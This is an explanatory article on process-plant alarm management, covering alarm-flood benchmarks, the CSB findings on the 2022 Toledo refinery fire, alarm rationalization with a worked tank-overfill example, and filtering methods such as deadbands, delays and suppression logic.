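In the early 2000s, the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium compared alarm rates at its members' plants with the EEMUA limits. Reising and Montgomery collected one to three months of data from each of 37 consoles, mostly in North America. The average was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes and the median was 1.77. About a third of the consoles stayed below one alarm in ten minutes, and roughly another quarter had between one and two, so the limit for steady operation was demanding but achievable.

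None of the 37 consoles stayed within the limit for upsets throughout the study. Two came close, with no more than 20 alarms in any ten minutes, but they may not have had a serious upset during that time. The other 35 all had periods with more than 30 alarms in ten minutes, and 24 of them exceeded 100 at least once. EEMUA would expect the operators at those 24 consoles to have stopped using the alarm system during those peaks.

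The averages included upsets, which made normal operation look slightly worse than it was. But members mostly sent data from their better consoles, because those had data readily available, so the industry as a whole probably did worse.

One participating site had been reviewing its alarms for ten years and still had high average alarm rates. It then began routinely tracking and fixing its most frequent alarms, and its average fell by about 75% within six months. However, its alarm rates were still high after major upsets. Repairing a chattering sensor lowers the average because it removes alarms that occur every day. It doesn't prevent floods, because most alarms in a flood come from instruments that work properly and produce no alarms the rest of the month.

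Reising and Montgomery also looked for practices associated with low average alarm rates. Rates were lower at consoles where staff had reviewed more of the alarms and identified the most troublesome ones more often. But rates tended to be higher where staff checked the average more often. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that monitoring alone isn't enough. Plants with bad alarms may also have had more reason to monitor them. All the factors together explained only about half of the variation between consoles.

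Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, where an explosion killed two people in 1998, is a more extreme case. Its operators dealt with at least 300 or 400 alarms a day, according to a passage from Andrew Hopkins's book on the accident that Human Factors 101 reproduces. That is two or three per ten minutes, about the same as the consortium's average a few years later. But during one incident, Esso's investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 118 per ten minutes.

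More recent surveys are less informative because they rely on what people report doing instead of on alarm counts. ARC Advisory Group surveyed almost 200 users, consultants and suppliers for Control Global's *Alarm awareness, management on the upswing* (2016), and almost half had carried out an alarm review on site. This suggests that awareness had grown, but it doesn't show how many alarms their operators were getting, and people who answer a survey on alarm management are likely to be interested in it already.

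Some plants are evidently still far from meeting the limits. Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (2026) describes a project at Rompetrol Rafinare to bring its alarms into line with EEMUA 191. The 95% figure is promotional and comes from a single customer. If it's right, the refinery was producing at least twenty times as many alarms before the project as it does now, more than two decades after EEMUA published its limits.

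### A bad day in Toledo

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) argued against monthly averages after the fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, which killed two workers on 20 September 2022. In *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the CSB points out that 1% of a month is about 7.2 hours. A plant could have a seven-hour flood every month, all on one operator's shift, and still meet ISA's 1% target for time in flood.

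CSB obtained these figures for the console that controlled the units involved:

| Period in 2022 | Average alarms per hour | Ten-minute slots with more than 10 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4.85 | 0.18% |
| February | 5.65 | 0.30% |
| March | 8.13 | 1.32% |
| July (startup) | 31.17 | 13.13% |
| August (startup) | 15.39 | 3.94% |
| 19 September | 9.46 | 0.69% |
| 20 September | 254.50 | 68.75% |

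In January the console was well within both standards. It averaged 0.8 alarms per ten minutes and had more than ten alarms in only about eight of the month's ten-minute periods. The alarm rate was unremarkable even on 19 September, the day before the fire.

On 20 September the rate reached 10 alarms in ten minutes at about 7 a.m. and stayed at or above that level in all but two ten-minute periods until the fire at 6:46 p.m. The system recorded 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. At January's rate of 4.85 an hour, it would have recorded about 3,600 in that whole month.

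Under the usual rule, a flood ends only when fewer than five alarms occur in ten minutes. By that measure, the operators had two floods that day before the fire. The first lasted from about 7:00 a.m. to 4:20 p.m. It continued through a ten-minute period with five alarms in the morning and ended in the afternoon, when a period had only three. The second flood began ten minutes later and was still going when the vapour ignited. From the start of the night shift at about 4:50 p.m., every ten-minute period had between 24 and 281 alarms.

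The console raised 765 alarms in the 75 minutes up to 6:45 p.m. Six alarms accounted for almost half the total, and the most frequent went off 22 times in one minute, so the count may partly reflect chatter. But the 765 alarms came from 203 different tags, the labels that identify points in the control system. Counting each tag only once still gives about 27 per ten minutes. That is close to the rate at which the professionals in the pipeline simulator began to fall behind, and they weren't trying to control a refinery at the same time.

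The repeated alarm also mattered because it signalled high flow from one unit into the drum that mixes the refinery's fuel gas, and liquid was entering the fuel gas system by that route. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. Repetition might have drawn attention to the alarm on a quiet day, but here it mostly added to the number of alarms operators faced.

At 6:10 p.m. a high-level alarm sounded for the drum. It was colour-coded as high priority, but a board operator didn't radio the workers outside until 6:17, just after a second, higher alarm had gone off. Between 6:10 and 6:17 the console received 55 alarms. One person would have needed 45 minutes to handle them at 49 seconds each, or almost 24 minutes at the 26 seconds measured in the pipeline tests. The load per person was somewhat lower, because more than one operator was working that evening at a console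 that normally had one. Still, the priority colour didn't bring a prompt response, whereas operators in the simulator kept answering urgent alarms promptly at 30 alarms in ten minutes.

CSB concluded that the alarm flood contributed to the accident by distracting the operators and delaying their response. One of them told investigators that he remembered feeling "very overwhelmed". CSB believes that with fewer alarms they could have found the source of the liquid and closed the valve in time. But they were also dealing with failed safeguards and hours of cascading faults, so fewer alarms would have improved their chances without guaranteeing success.

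### Would the monthly figure have hidden it?

CSB's seven-hour example is correct, but Toledo's flood lasted too long to fit it. On 20 September, 99 of the day's 144 ten-minute slots (68.75%) had more than ten alarms, including some after the fire. Those 99 slots are 2.3% of the 4,320 in September, so the refinery would have missed ISA's 1% target even if no other slot that month had more than ten alarms.

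But a manager looking at 2.3% would have had no reason to think September was unusual, because the figure was higher in August and almost six times as high in July. The average alarm rate would have been even more reassuring. If the other 29 days had been like January, September would have averaged 13 alarms an hour, or 2.2 per ten minutes. That is slightly better than the average in the consortium's benchmark, even though the operators had a nine-hour flood that month and then a worse one.

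The percentage counts a ten-minute slot with 11 alarms the same as one with 281. It also doesn't show whether the slots were scattered over a month or followed one another on a single shift. Slots with 11 alarms are a nuisance when they occur once a day, but the same number of slots in a row can exhaust an operator and leave nobody time to catch up.

A target for single floods would be useful for making a plant examine earlier upsets before a worse one. Like a monthly figure, it would come too late to help with the flood it measured, and it wouldn't stop alarms from arriving. The July startup at Toledo was an opportunity for such an examination. That month, 13% of slots had more than ten alarms, about 98 hours in total, and CSB put July in "challenging", the worst of BP's three performance classes. BP's guidance required weekly reviews and an action plan for consoles in that class. CSB didn't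 determine whether the refinery had complied over the long term.

BP also had its own measure of peak alarm rate, which put anything above 50 alarms in ten minutes in the worst class. On 20 September the console exceeded that level for a total of four hours. But this was a secondary measure, and the required reviews applied to the primary ones, which were averages and percentages. BP had partly filled the gap in ISA's standard and the flood happened anyway, so it is doubtful that a new limit in the standard would have been enough unless someone at the refinery had been obliged to act on it.

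### A target for a single flood

ISA-18.2 recommends that plants analyse their alarm floods, recording the number of floods and each one's duration, alarm count and peak alarm rate, but states that "no targets are provided for these metrics". In June 2024 CSB recommended that ISA revise the standard to include targets for all four. At a minimum, it wanted the standard to set a peak rate above which a plant would have to improve its alarms.

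Choosing that rate won't be easy. In the consortium's benchmark, 35 of 37 consoles went far beyond ten alarms in ten minutes. Almost every upset at almost every plant would exceed a trigger set at that level, so it wouldn't help anyone decide which floods to investigate first. CSB pointed to the consortium's own guideline, which calls for an assessment whenever the peak exceeds 50 alarms in ten minutes. That threshold seems more practical, but it's twice the rate at which experienced operators could keep up in the simulator, so a peak below 50 wouldn't show that a plant's operators were coping.

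The refinery, now under the Ohio Refining Company, has already made changes in response to a separate recommendation. Its June 2023 alarm rules had repeated the monthly measure. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* on the refinery, the company then added EEMUA's limits for upsets and began to analyse floods daily as well as monthly. It also lists every time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, and the process control team reviews each entry and decides what to do. CSB closed that recommendation in December 2024, noting that a review of the alarms had also significantly improved the console in question.

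ISA has agreed to make the change but hasn't yet published it. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) on the standard records that ISA intended to implement the recommendation and had supplied a plan and timetable. CSB accepted this on 13 May 2025 and left the recommendation open until ISA finishes the work. It was not among the three recommendations CSB closed in May 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026), and the 2016 edition still appears to be current. Plants that want a limit for a single flood therefore have to take one from EEMUA or the consortium, or set their own.

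## How is it decided which alarms should exist?

A manager can tell from the alarm rate that a console has too many alarms, but not which ones to remove. To decide that, a team goes through the alarms one at a time and judges whether each is worth having, a process engineers call rationalization. Many alarms can usually be removed. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites a 1983 study by Kragt and Bonten in which only 7% of alarms led the operator to do anything.

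### Where the review fits

Rationalization is one of ten stages in the ISA-18.2 life cycle, which ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) reproduces. A site first writes its alarm philosophy, which sets out what counts as an alarm, how to assign priorities and who may approve changes. In the identification stage, it gathers candidates from safety studies, accident investigations and, in an existing plant, the alarms already in the control system. The rationalization team decides which candidates to keep and gives each alarm it keeps a setpoint and a priority. During detailed design, engineers choose deadbands and delays, and sometimes logic that hides an alarm when it doesn't apply. Implementation means loading the settings, testing them and training the operators. The alarms then go into operation, with periods of maintenance when technicians repair or test them.

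Monitoring, management of change and audit make up the rest of the cycle. Technicians repair faulty sensors found during monitoring, while a badly chosen alarm goes through a change request and another review. An audit compares the site's practice with its alarm philosophy and may lead the site to rewrite the philosophy.

A new plant has to start with the alarm philosophy. For existing plants, *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, a white paper from the control-system maker Rockwell Automation, recommends starting with monitoring. Alarms that go off constantly for no good reason, known as bad actors, can make up as much as 80% of the alarm load, and fixing them early helps win support for the slower full review.

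### Who asks what

Drawing on a draft ISA report, Rockwell Automation recommends that process engineers, operators from different shifts, a control engineer and an alarm specialist attend alarm reviews full time. Experts in safety, maintenance and instruments join when needed. The consultancy exida, which sells software for these reviews, considers four or five people the best team size. A new plant has no alarm history and nobody who has run it, so ISA's *Alarm Identification and Rationalization* (2016) suggests using operators from similar plants and warns that some alarms may need a second review once the plant is running.

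The team takes each alarm in turn and asks five questions:

- What has gone wrong? The team lists the likely causes, and the other readings that would confirm the alarm is genuine. A pump that stops because somebody stopped it is no reason for an alarm.
- What happens if nobody acts? The consequence has to be direct. Harm that would follow only if some other equipment failed too doesn't count, since one could justify almost any alarm by imagining enough failures.
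- What can the operator do about it? Pressing the acknowledge button is not an answer.
- How long is there? If the operator can't check the alarm and correct the fault in time, the plant needs an automatic shutdown instead.
- Does another alarm already report the same thing? If so, the team keeps the one that best indicates the root cause.

An alarm has to pass all five questions, and the team records its reasons for rejecting one that doesn't. The last question often comes up when the same measurement has both a high and a high-high alarm. Rockwell Automation would keep both only if they differ in cause, consequence or action. If the operator would close the same valve for the same reason at either level, one alarm is enough.

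### Setting the priority

The team assigns a priority from the severity of the consequence and the time available. This is the grid Rockwell Automation gives as an example:

| Time to respond | Minor consequence | Major consequence | Severe consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 minutes | Rework the alarm | Rework the alarm | Rework the alarm |
| 15 to 30 minutes | Medium | Medium | High |
| 5 to 15 minutes | Medium | High | Highest |
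| Under 5 minutes | High | Highest | Redesign |

(The lowest level here is "medium". Most sites would call the three levels low, medium and high, as the white paper itself does elsewhere.)

A minor consequence is, for instance, a loss below $50,000 or an injury that causes no lost workdays. A death, serious harm outside the site or a loss above $500,000 is severe. The team rates harm to people, harm to the environment and financial loss separately, and normally uses the worst of the three to choose the column. If the operator has more than half an hour to respond, the alarm comes too early to be urgent, and the team should rework it. If someone could die and the operator has less than five minutes to act, the grid has no priority for the alarm, because nobody should be relying on a person to respond that fast.

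The guides aim for roughly 80% low-priority alarms, 15% medium and 5% high, to keep high-priority alarms rare enough to stand out. This target assumes that small faults are much more common than dangerous ones, which ought to be true of a well-designed plant. It doesn't come from the grid, where the three levels take up similar numbers of boxes. At one alarm every ten minutes, a 12-hour shift brings 72 alarms, and three or four of them would be high priority. If half were high priority, the operator would get 36 and could no longer stop other work for each one. Operators in the pipeline simulator hurried through the low-priority alarms, which works only when most alarms are low priority.

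A team could also meet the target by downgrading correctly prioritized alarms, which would not make the plant safer. When the mix of priorities is far from the target, the IChemE Safety Centre recommends a fuller review instead of adjusting priorities one alarm at a time.

### One tank from start to finish

After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the Process Safety Leadership Group, a group of British regulators and companies, published *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). One of its worked examples for tank alarms describes a tank with a wall 22 metres high and a floating roof, a lid that rises with the fuel. The roof and its seals need 1.6 metres of space, so the tank is full at 20.4 metres. Above that level, the roof would be damaged or fuel would escape. At the fastest filling rate, 1,100 cubic metres an hour, the level rises 2.43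 metres an hour, or about 4 centimetres a minute.

The company timed its staff in emergency drills, from the alarm to the moment the flow stopped, and adopted a cautious figure of 10 minutes for all its tanks. The setpoint follows from these numbers:

- Rise during the response: 2.43 metres an hour × 10/60 of an hour = 0.4 metres
- Setpoint: 20.4 − 0.4 = 20.0 metres

This is the high-high alarm, which has its own sensor. The ordinary high alarm uses the tank's main gauge and is set another 10 minutes of filling time lower, at 19.6 metres. Operators end a normal fill at 19.2 metres, far enough below the high alarm that surges in the level or fuel expanding in the heat shouldn't set it off.

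Response time affects this calculation more than anything else. API 2350, an American standard on tank overfills, sets default minimum times for sites that haven't worked out their own. According to Inspenet, an energy industry website, they range from 15 to 60 minutes depending on the tank's category. With 15 minutes, the high-high alarm on this tank would move down to 19.8 metres, and with 60 minutes to just under 18, losing some 900 cubic metres of storage. Companies therefore have a financial reason to assume that their operators are quick, and timed drills are a good way to check that assumption. In another example in the British report, the operator has only 5 minutes, but an automatic trip closes the inlet if the operator is late.

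The high-high alarm easily passes the five questions. A fuel spill that could ignite is a severe consequence and operators have 10 minutes to act, so the alarm's priority on the grid is "highest". The high alarm sounds 20 minutes before the overflow, so its priority is "high". Although the company confirmed that operators would take the same actions for both, neither alarm is redundant, because they use different sensors. If the main gauge sticks, the high alarm will never sound, leaving only the high-high alarm.

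The record for the high-high alarm might look like this. The level and the time come from the British example, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setpoint | 20.0 metres, on the independent sensor |
| Likely causes | Nobody stopped the transfer at 19.2 metres; fuel is going to the wrong tank; the main gauge reads low |
| If nobody acts | Fuel overflows and may ignite |
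| Action | Close the inlet valve, then tell the sender to stop pumping |
| How to confirm | After closing the valve, compare the gauge with the volume pumped |
| Time available | 10 minutes |
| Priority | Highest |
| Class | Highly managed |

Suppose the installer also switched on the default alarms at 80% and 90% of the main gauge's range. Too many projects still do this, according to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a white paper from another maker of control systems. On a 22-metre range, 80% is 17.6 metres, so at full flow the alarm would sound about 40 minutes before the end of every normal fill. At that point nothing has gone wrong, the operator has nothing to do, and ignoring the alarm does no harm. The team deletes it and records why. The 90% default, at 19.8 metres, goes too, because it only repeats the high alarm five minutes later on the same gauge.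 If operators want a reminder that the tank is nearly full, they can have a silent notice, like the one the company in the British example has at 18.8 metres.

### The database and the highly managed alarms

Records like this one make up the master alarm database, the site's authorized list of alarms and settings. Engineers load these settings into the control system, and in many systems an operator can call up the causes and recommended action when an alarm sounds. The database also helps with later reviews. Siemens points out that engineers are often afraid to remove an old alarm because somebody "obviously" had a reason for it, and with a record they can look up the reason.

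The last line of the record gives the alarm's class. A class groups alarms that need the same training, testing and paperwork, whereas priority sets the order in which the operator answers them. A highly managed alarm needs more of these than other alarms do, typically because the site counts on it to prevent a major accident. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* distinguishes two levels, and at the lower one the alarm and the operator's response together cut the risk by a factor of up to ten. If a site claims a larger reduction, it has to treat the whole chain of sensor, alarm, operator and valve as a safety instrumented system. Such a claim means that the chain, including the operator, fails less than once in every ten times the plant needs it.

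*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* sets out the conditions for such a claim. The response should be in the operating instructions, and operators should have practised it well. Somebody must always be there to hear the alarm and be able to pick it out among many others. The sensor has to be independent of whatever caused the trouble, so a site can't count an alarm on the main gauge as protection against that gauge failing. The report warns that even then, operators may respond less reliably in an emergency. The label also achieves nothing if the alarm isn't tested, as the drum alarm that failed to sound at Texas City showed.

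### What plants report afterwards

Published results are good, but most come from people with a commercial interest or a stake in the project. *From alarm floods to highly protected status*, by Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, describes a review at Solvay's chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, where all three worked. Most alarms there had been "critical" by default, and the alarm horn had been off since the plant was commissioned because it sounded so often. The team reviewed about 9,000 alarms in six months and cut the alarm load by 84%. Standing alarms fell from three or four pages to 10 or 12 active at a time, and the horn was turned back on. The article also praises exida, Emerson and a local Emerson partner, which Solvay had hired to help.

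The Pasadena review team met twice a month for at most five and a half hours, or about 66 hours in all, which is less than half a minute per alarm. The reviewers must have done much of the work outside the meetings or copied decisions across groups of similar alarms. Copying is sensible for forty identical pumps, but alarms that needed individual discussion may not have received it.

Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues describe a larger problem in Kuwait, where their company had added 33 units and 200,000 alarm points to its Mina Abdullah refinery, and each operator in one section was getting more than 450 alarms an hour. The staff wrote their own software and held review workshops, and they report that alarm counts later fell more than 30-fold. If the rate of 450 an hour fell by that much, each operator would still get about 15 an hour, or 2.5 every ten minutes, which is slightly above ISA's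 upper limit of about two.

Two other reports are closer to advertising. Automation World's *35 Percent Reduction in Alarms at an Oil Refinery* reports that Irving Oil reviewed over 4,000 tags in seven weeks, removed 35% of its configured alarms and cut the daily alarm rate on two units by 45%. The article gives much of the credit to the software. Honeywell's *Shell achieves 90% reduction in operator alarm loading* is a sales case study about a site in Argentina where each operator had been getting 60 to 80 alarms an hour. A 90% cut would leave six to eight an hour, at least double Shell's target of three.

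Even if these numbers are accurate, they can't show how much the full review contributed. If bad actors make up as much as 80% of the alarm load, a plant could get most of an 84% reduction by repairing a few dozen sensors, without asking the five questions. The results are also mostly averages, which are a poor guide to the next major upset.

### Objections to the review

The obvious complaint about reviewing every alarm is the time it takes. Spending one minute on each of Mina Abdullah's 200,000 alarms would keep five people busy for more than 3,300 hours, and a careful review takes longer than a minute. In *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries*, the consultants Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015) estimate that their own tool takes about 15 minutes for each critical alarm. It checks 35 points, from whether the operator will notice the alarm to whether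 the right controls are within reach. If 5% of Pasadena's 9,000 alarms were critical, reviewing those alone would take about 112 hours.

The IChemE Safety Centre accepts that a full review is very resource-intensive. It says an existing plant may start with its "bad actor" alarms and go further only if the alarm figures stay poor. A team can also estimate the benefit in advance by applying the proposed changes to last month's alarm log. This is reasonable advice for reducing noise, but it won't find missing or broken alarms. The Pasadena team's review had finding missing alarms as one of its aims, and it also uncovered faulty transmitters.

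Removing alarms may leave operators with a poorer understanding of the plant. Meeting the EEMUA limits can mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten, and some companies told the Energy Institute, a professional body in London, that they were struggling to do this without hurting operators' awareness. The institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) explains that experienced operators often recognize a fault from a pattern of alarms, so an alarm that looks redundant on paper may be the early sign that makes them check for other symptoms. The guidance therefore advises caution about removing long-standing alarms or turning them into alerts, even when they require no physical action.

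This conflicts less than it seems to with the rule that every alarm needs an action. If operators say they always check the pump when a certain alarm sounds, then checking the pump is the action, and the team can write it down and apply the other four questions. An engineer reading a list won't know about such habits, which is a strong reason to include operators from several shifts in the discussion. The Energy Institute also gives reasons not to rely too heavily on these habits. New operators haven't learned the patterns, and experienced ones may settle on a first diagnosis and disregard alarms that don't fit it. Plants with a training simulator can test the shorter list with their operators before it goes live.

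Plants also lose knowledge when the reviewers leave. A good review depends on the most experienced operators, who know which alarm comes first in a failure and which ones are unreliable. A few years later they have retired, and nobody at the plant remembers making the alarm list. Scofield and colleagues reply that the review preserves this knowledge, since the team writes it into the help screens and the junior operators hear it discussed. This is partly true, but a database entry contains the answer the team agreed on and seldom their doubts, and it will be wrong as soon as somebody changes the plant without updating it.

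### Keeping the list as the team left it

Management of change is meant to prevent that. Anyone who wants to add, remove or alter an alarm has to give a reason, and reviewers ask the same questions about the alarm that the original team asked. Once an authorized person approves the change, engineers update the database and the control system together, test the alarm and tell every shift.

Without such a procedure, the number of alarms tends to creep back up, because adding one is still the easiest response to any incident. Alarms also tend to get lost, for instance when an operator who is tired of the noise moves a setpoint to a value the process won't reach instead of shelving the alarm, or when a technician disables an alarm for a repair and forgets to re-enable it. Siemens lists settings that differ between operators as a typical sign that a plant has no control over changes.

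Software can find some of this drift by comparing the database with the live system. At Mina Abdullah, Al-Mutairi and colleagues found that the contractors' alarm lists didn't match what the contractors had installed. Their tool now compares the two alarm by alarm, and staff attach its reports to each change request. Irving Oil's software also enforces the approved settings every day. This undoes unauthorized changes, but it also restores a bad setting if someone approved it.

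The Energy Institute notes that change procedures can make removing even a single alarm laborious, so a plant may keep a useless one because nobody has time to remove it. Submitting all the changes from a review together makes this easier and lets the approver consider their combined effect.

Some dangerous changes don't alter the alarm system. If the company in the tank example fitted pumps that filled the tank 50% faster, the high-high alarm would still sound at 20.0 metres and its record would still show 10 minutes, but the level would reach 20.4 metres in about six and a half minutes. Comparing the database with the control system would not reveal the problem, because both would contain the same outdated setpoint. The company in the British example reviews its response times whenever it makes a relevant change, but this would catch the problem only if new pumps counted as a relevant change.

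## How does a control system filter alarms by itself, and what does that miss?

Even a well-reviewed list of alarms produces some useless ones, because sensor readings flicker and machines stop. Engineers therefore program the control system with fixed rules for which alarms reach the operator and when. The mildest rules hold an alarm back for a few seconds. The most powerful hide dozens of alarms at once after a machine trips, and they work only if the engineers correctly foresaw what a trip looks like. Engineers can at least read and test these rules line by line, which is seldom possible with a filter that learns from data.

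### Deadbands

Chatter is the easiest problem to filter out, and a large one. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of 75 alarm systems in which chattering alarms made up over 70% of the total on average, and another estimate of 10% to 60%. In the paper's own example, from a power station in Shandong, China, an alarm on the spread between 54 temperature sensors went off 105 times in an hour, never lasting longer than two readings taken a second apart.

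The usual remedy is a deadband, like the one between 8.5 and 8.3 metres on the storage tank. Suppose a measurement hovers at its setpoint, with an even chance each second of reading above or below it. Without a deadband, the alarm stays off for two seconds on average and then on for two, so the cycle lasts four seconds and the operator gets 900 alarms an hour. If a deadband is wide enough that only one reading in 20 falls below the clearing level, the alarm still comes on after two seconds on average but takes 20 to clear. The cycle then lasts 22 seconds, and the operator gets about 164 alarms an hour.

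However, the deadband also keeps the alarm on for 91% of the time instead of half. If the deadband is too wide, an operator who has fixed the problem may wait a long time to see the alarm clear. The calculation uses the model from Adnan, Izadi and Chen's *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, where an alarm switches between on and off with a fixed probability at each reading.

### Delays

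An on-delay holds an alarm back until the measurement has stayed beyond its setpoint for a set time or number of readings. An off-delay keeps the alarm active until the measurement has stayed back within the setpoint for a set time or number of readings. In the Shandong example, an on-delay of three readings would have removed all 105 alarms, since none lasted that long. A genuine rise would have set off the alarm two seconds later.

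To judge whether a delay is worth having, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Performance Assessment and Design for Univariate Alarm Systems*, use three measures for an alarm on a single measurement:

- False-alarm rate: how often the alarm is on when nothing is wrong.
- Missed-alarm rate: how often the alarm is off during a fault.
- Detection delay: the time from the start of a fault until the alarm comes on.

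Suppose an alarm sounds only after *n* readings in a row exceed its setpoint. Each reading exceeds the setpoint with probability *p* = 0.1 in normal running and *d* = 0.9 in a fault. The false-alarm rate is the chance that *n* readings in a row all exceed the setpoint in normal running, which is *pⁿ*. The missed-alarm rate is the chance that they don't all exceed it in a fault, which is 1 − *dⁿ*.

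It takes 1/*d* = 1.11 readings on average to get one above the setpoint. To get two in a row, the system must first get one and then take another reading. That reading completes the pair with probability *d*; otherwise the count restarts from zero. The average wait is (1.11 + 1)/0.9 = 2.35 readings for two in a row and (2.35 + 1)/0.9 = 3.72 for three. For *n* in a row, it is (1 − *dⁿ*)/((1 − *d*)*dⁿ*).

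| Readings needed in a row | False-alarm rate | Missed-alarm rate | Mean wait in a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.1 readings |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 2.3 readings |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 3.7 readings |

(Adnan and colleagues count the first reading of the fault as zero, so their waits come out about one reading shorter.)

At one reading a second, requiring three consecutive readings past the limit instead of one lengthens the interval between false alarms from about 11 seconds to 18.5 minutes. It also delays real alarms by an average of 2.6 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a tank with 25 minutes to spare, but it may be too long for a machine that can wreck itself in seconds.

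The missed-alarm rate of 27.1% is the share of readings during a long fault when the alarm would be off, not the share of long faults it would miss. If a fault persists, the alarm will come on sooner or later, but a single low reading clears it again. An off-delay greatly reduces this time off. If the alarm also needs three low readings in a row to clear, the formulas of Adnan and colleagues give a missed-alarm rate of about 0.3%. The false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%, and the wait for the first alarm hardly changes. But if a fault lasts exactly three readings, the alarm will still fail to sound 27.1% of the time, whatever the off-delay.

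Raising the setpoint would also reduce false alarms. If the noise follows a bell curve with the same spread in normal running and in a fault, a setpoint that cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave the alarm off for about 70% of the readings in a fault. The alarm would take an average of 3.3 readings to come on, about the same as with the delay.

All these figures assume that each reading is independent of the one before, and real readings often aren't. A slow ripple on a tank can keep the level above the setpoint for ten readings in a row. Suppose one high reading in normal running is followed by another with probability 0.7. Three in a row then have a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 4.9%, which is 49 times the figure in the table. Wang, Yang and colleagues note that the formulas for deadbands and delays depend on this assumption, which is hard to avoid. Tulsyan and Gopaluni (2019),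 in *Univariate model-based deadband alarm design for nonlinear processes*, drop the assumption for deadbands, but their method needs a model of how the process changes over time.

Measuring *p* is also much easier than measuring *d*. A plant has months of normal readings, but it may never have had the fault that the alarm is meant to catch, so the missed-alarm rate for a rare fault may be little more than a guess. Xu and colleagues estimate both from past data by looking for shifts in the average, but Wang and colleagues note that separate records of normal and abnormal running are often unavailable.

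Some methods set the delay while the plant is running. Wang and Chen, in *Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation*, detect chatter from how long alarms last and how far apart they are, and apply delay timers to reduce it. This saves engineers from tuning thousands of alarms by hand. But a delay that grew during a noisy week will also hold back the next real alarm, so somebody should be able to see its current length.

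### Suppression by design

No reasonable delay will remove a low-flow alarm on a stopped pump, because the flow stays low as long as the pump is off. Wang and colleagues describe such a case at the Shandong power station. During an upset, a feedwater pump set off a high-flow alarm because it was delivering the extra water the operators had called for. It then shut down and set off a low-flow alarm. Both readings were correct, and neither meant the pump was faulty. To filter out such alarms, the control system needs information beyond the measurement itself, such as whether the pump is running.

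In suppression by design, the control system's own logic determines when to suppress an alarm. OPC Foundation's *Alarms*, part of a standard for exchanging data between industrial systems, distinguishes this from disabling an alarm, which stops the system from processing it at all. The guide *Principles for alarm systems design* makes a similar distinction between suppressed alarms, which are missing from the main displays but available at a more detailed level, and filtered alarms, which the operator can't find anywhere. If the logic is wrong, an operator can still look up a suppressed alarm.

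The simplest method is grouping, where one message such as "compressor trouble" stands for a dozen separate alarms. Honeywell's *Synopsis* of a 1997 meeting of practitioners records that grouping had little support from operators, although it could work well for redundant equipment. Operators probably disliked it because they have to open another screen to learn what the trouble is, and because a second fault in the same group may change nothing on the first screen unless engineers have set the message to flash again.

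A first-out display shows the first alarm in a related set and hides the rest. Emerson's *Advanced Alarming Modules* (2022) offers this for cases where one event sets off several alarms, and for identifying what started a trip. It works best on a single machine, where the order of events is clear. Wang and colleagues warn that the first alarm isn't always the cause, because the order also depends on the setpoints and how fast each measurement changes.

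A display that keeps only the first alarm in a flood can also hide the problem that later shuts the plant down. A flood at the Shandong plant in January 2014 began with a high-pressure alarm on the main steam line. The operators adjusted the coal feed in the wrong direction, then overcorrected by shutting down two coal mills. The water level in the boiler drum dropped almost to its very-low alarm, then shot up and triggered an emergency shutdown 13 minutes after the first alarm. Eighty alarms had come on by then. The first was accurate and useful, but showing it alone would have hidden the change in water level.

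Plant-state logic makes an alarm depend on what the equipment is doing. In Schneider Electric's *Example of 'By Expression' Suppression*, the system hides a set of flow and level alarms whenever the pump stops. The condition can also be another alarm. In Schneider Electric's *Example of 'By Alarm State' Suppression*, a "Mains Fail" alarm hides the alarms that a power failure would cause. The operator can list the affected items, and each item's status page shows which alarm is hiding it.

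Emerson's *Suppressing Plant Alarms* adds more specific rules. A high-high alarm can replace the high alarm on the same measurement. If a machine shuts down because of high vibration, the vibration alarm stays visible. If a transmitter and a switch both monitor a level, a good-quality signal from the transmitter can suppress the switch's alarm as redundant.

That last rule would have been dangerous at Texas City. "Good quality" normally means that the signal is valid, not that the reading is right. Even if the independent switch had worked, the rule could have hidden its alarm based on the transmitter's faulty reading. Two instruments that normally duplicate each other are most useful when they disagree, so it is safer to hide one's alarm only while the two readings agree.

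Flood suppression applies these methods to a whole machine or unit after a trip. ISA's *Enhanced and Advanced Alarm Methods* (2012) treats it as one use of state-based alarming. It warns that such methods add complexity and cost, and advises plants to get the basic methods right first. It expands on a clause of ISA-18.2 that contains no mandatory requirements, so a plant could conform to the standard without flood suppression.

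### One compressor trip

Suppose a motor-driven compressor takes gas from one unit and delivers it to another at higher pressure. (The details are invented, but the methods are the ones above.) At 10:00 its vibration reaches the trip limit, and the safety system opens the electrical breaker to stop the motor. Without suppression, the operator would get about 40 alarms in two minutes. With it, the alarms behave like this:

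| Alarm | After the trip | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor tripped | Sounds | One alarm for the whole event |
| High vibration | Stays visible | It caused the trip and affects whether a restart is safe |
| Low discharge flow, low discharge pressure, low motor current | Hidden | Every stop produces them |
| Low lubricating-oil pressure | Hidden only once the shaft has stopped | The bearings need oil while the shaft slows down |
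| High pressure upstream | Always visible | Gas is still arriving, and the operator may have to send it to the flare |
| Fire or gas leak | Always visible | A normal trip doesn't cause them |
| Discharge valve still open after 30 seconds | New alarm, used only after a trip | The shutdown is not going as planned |

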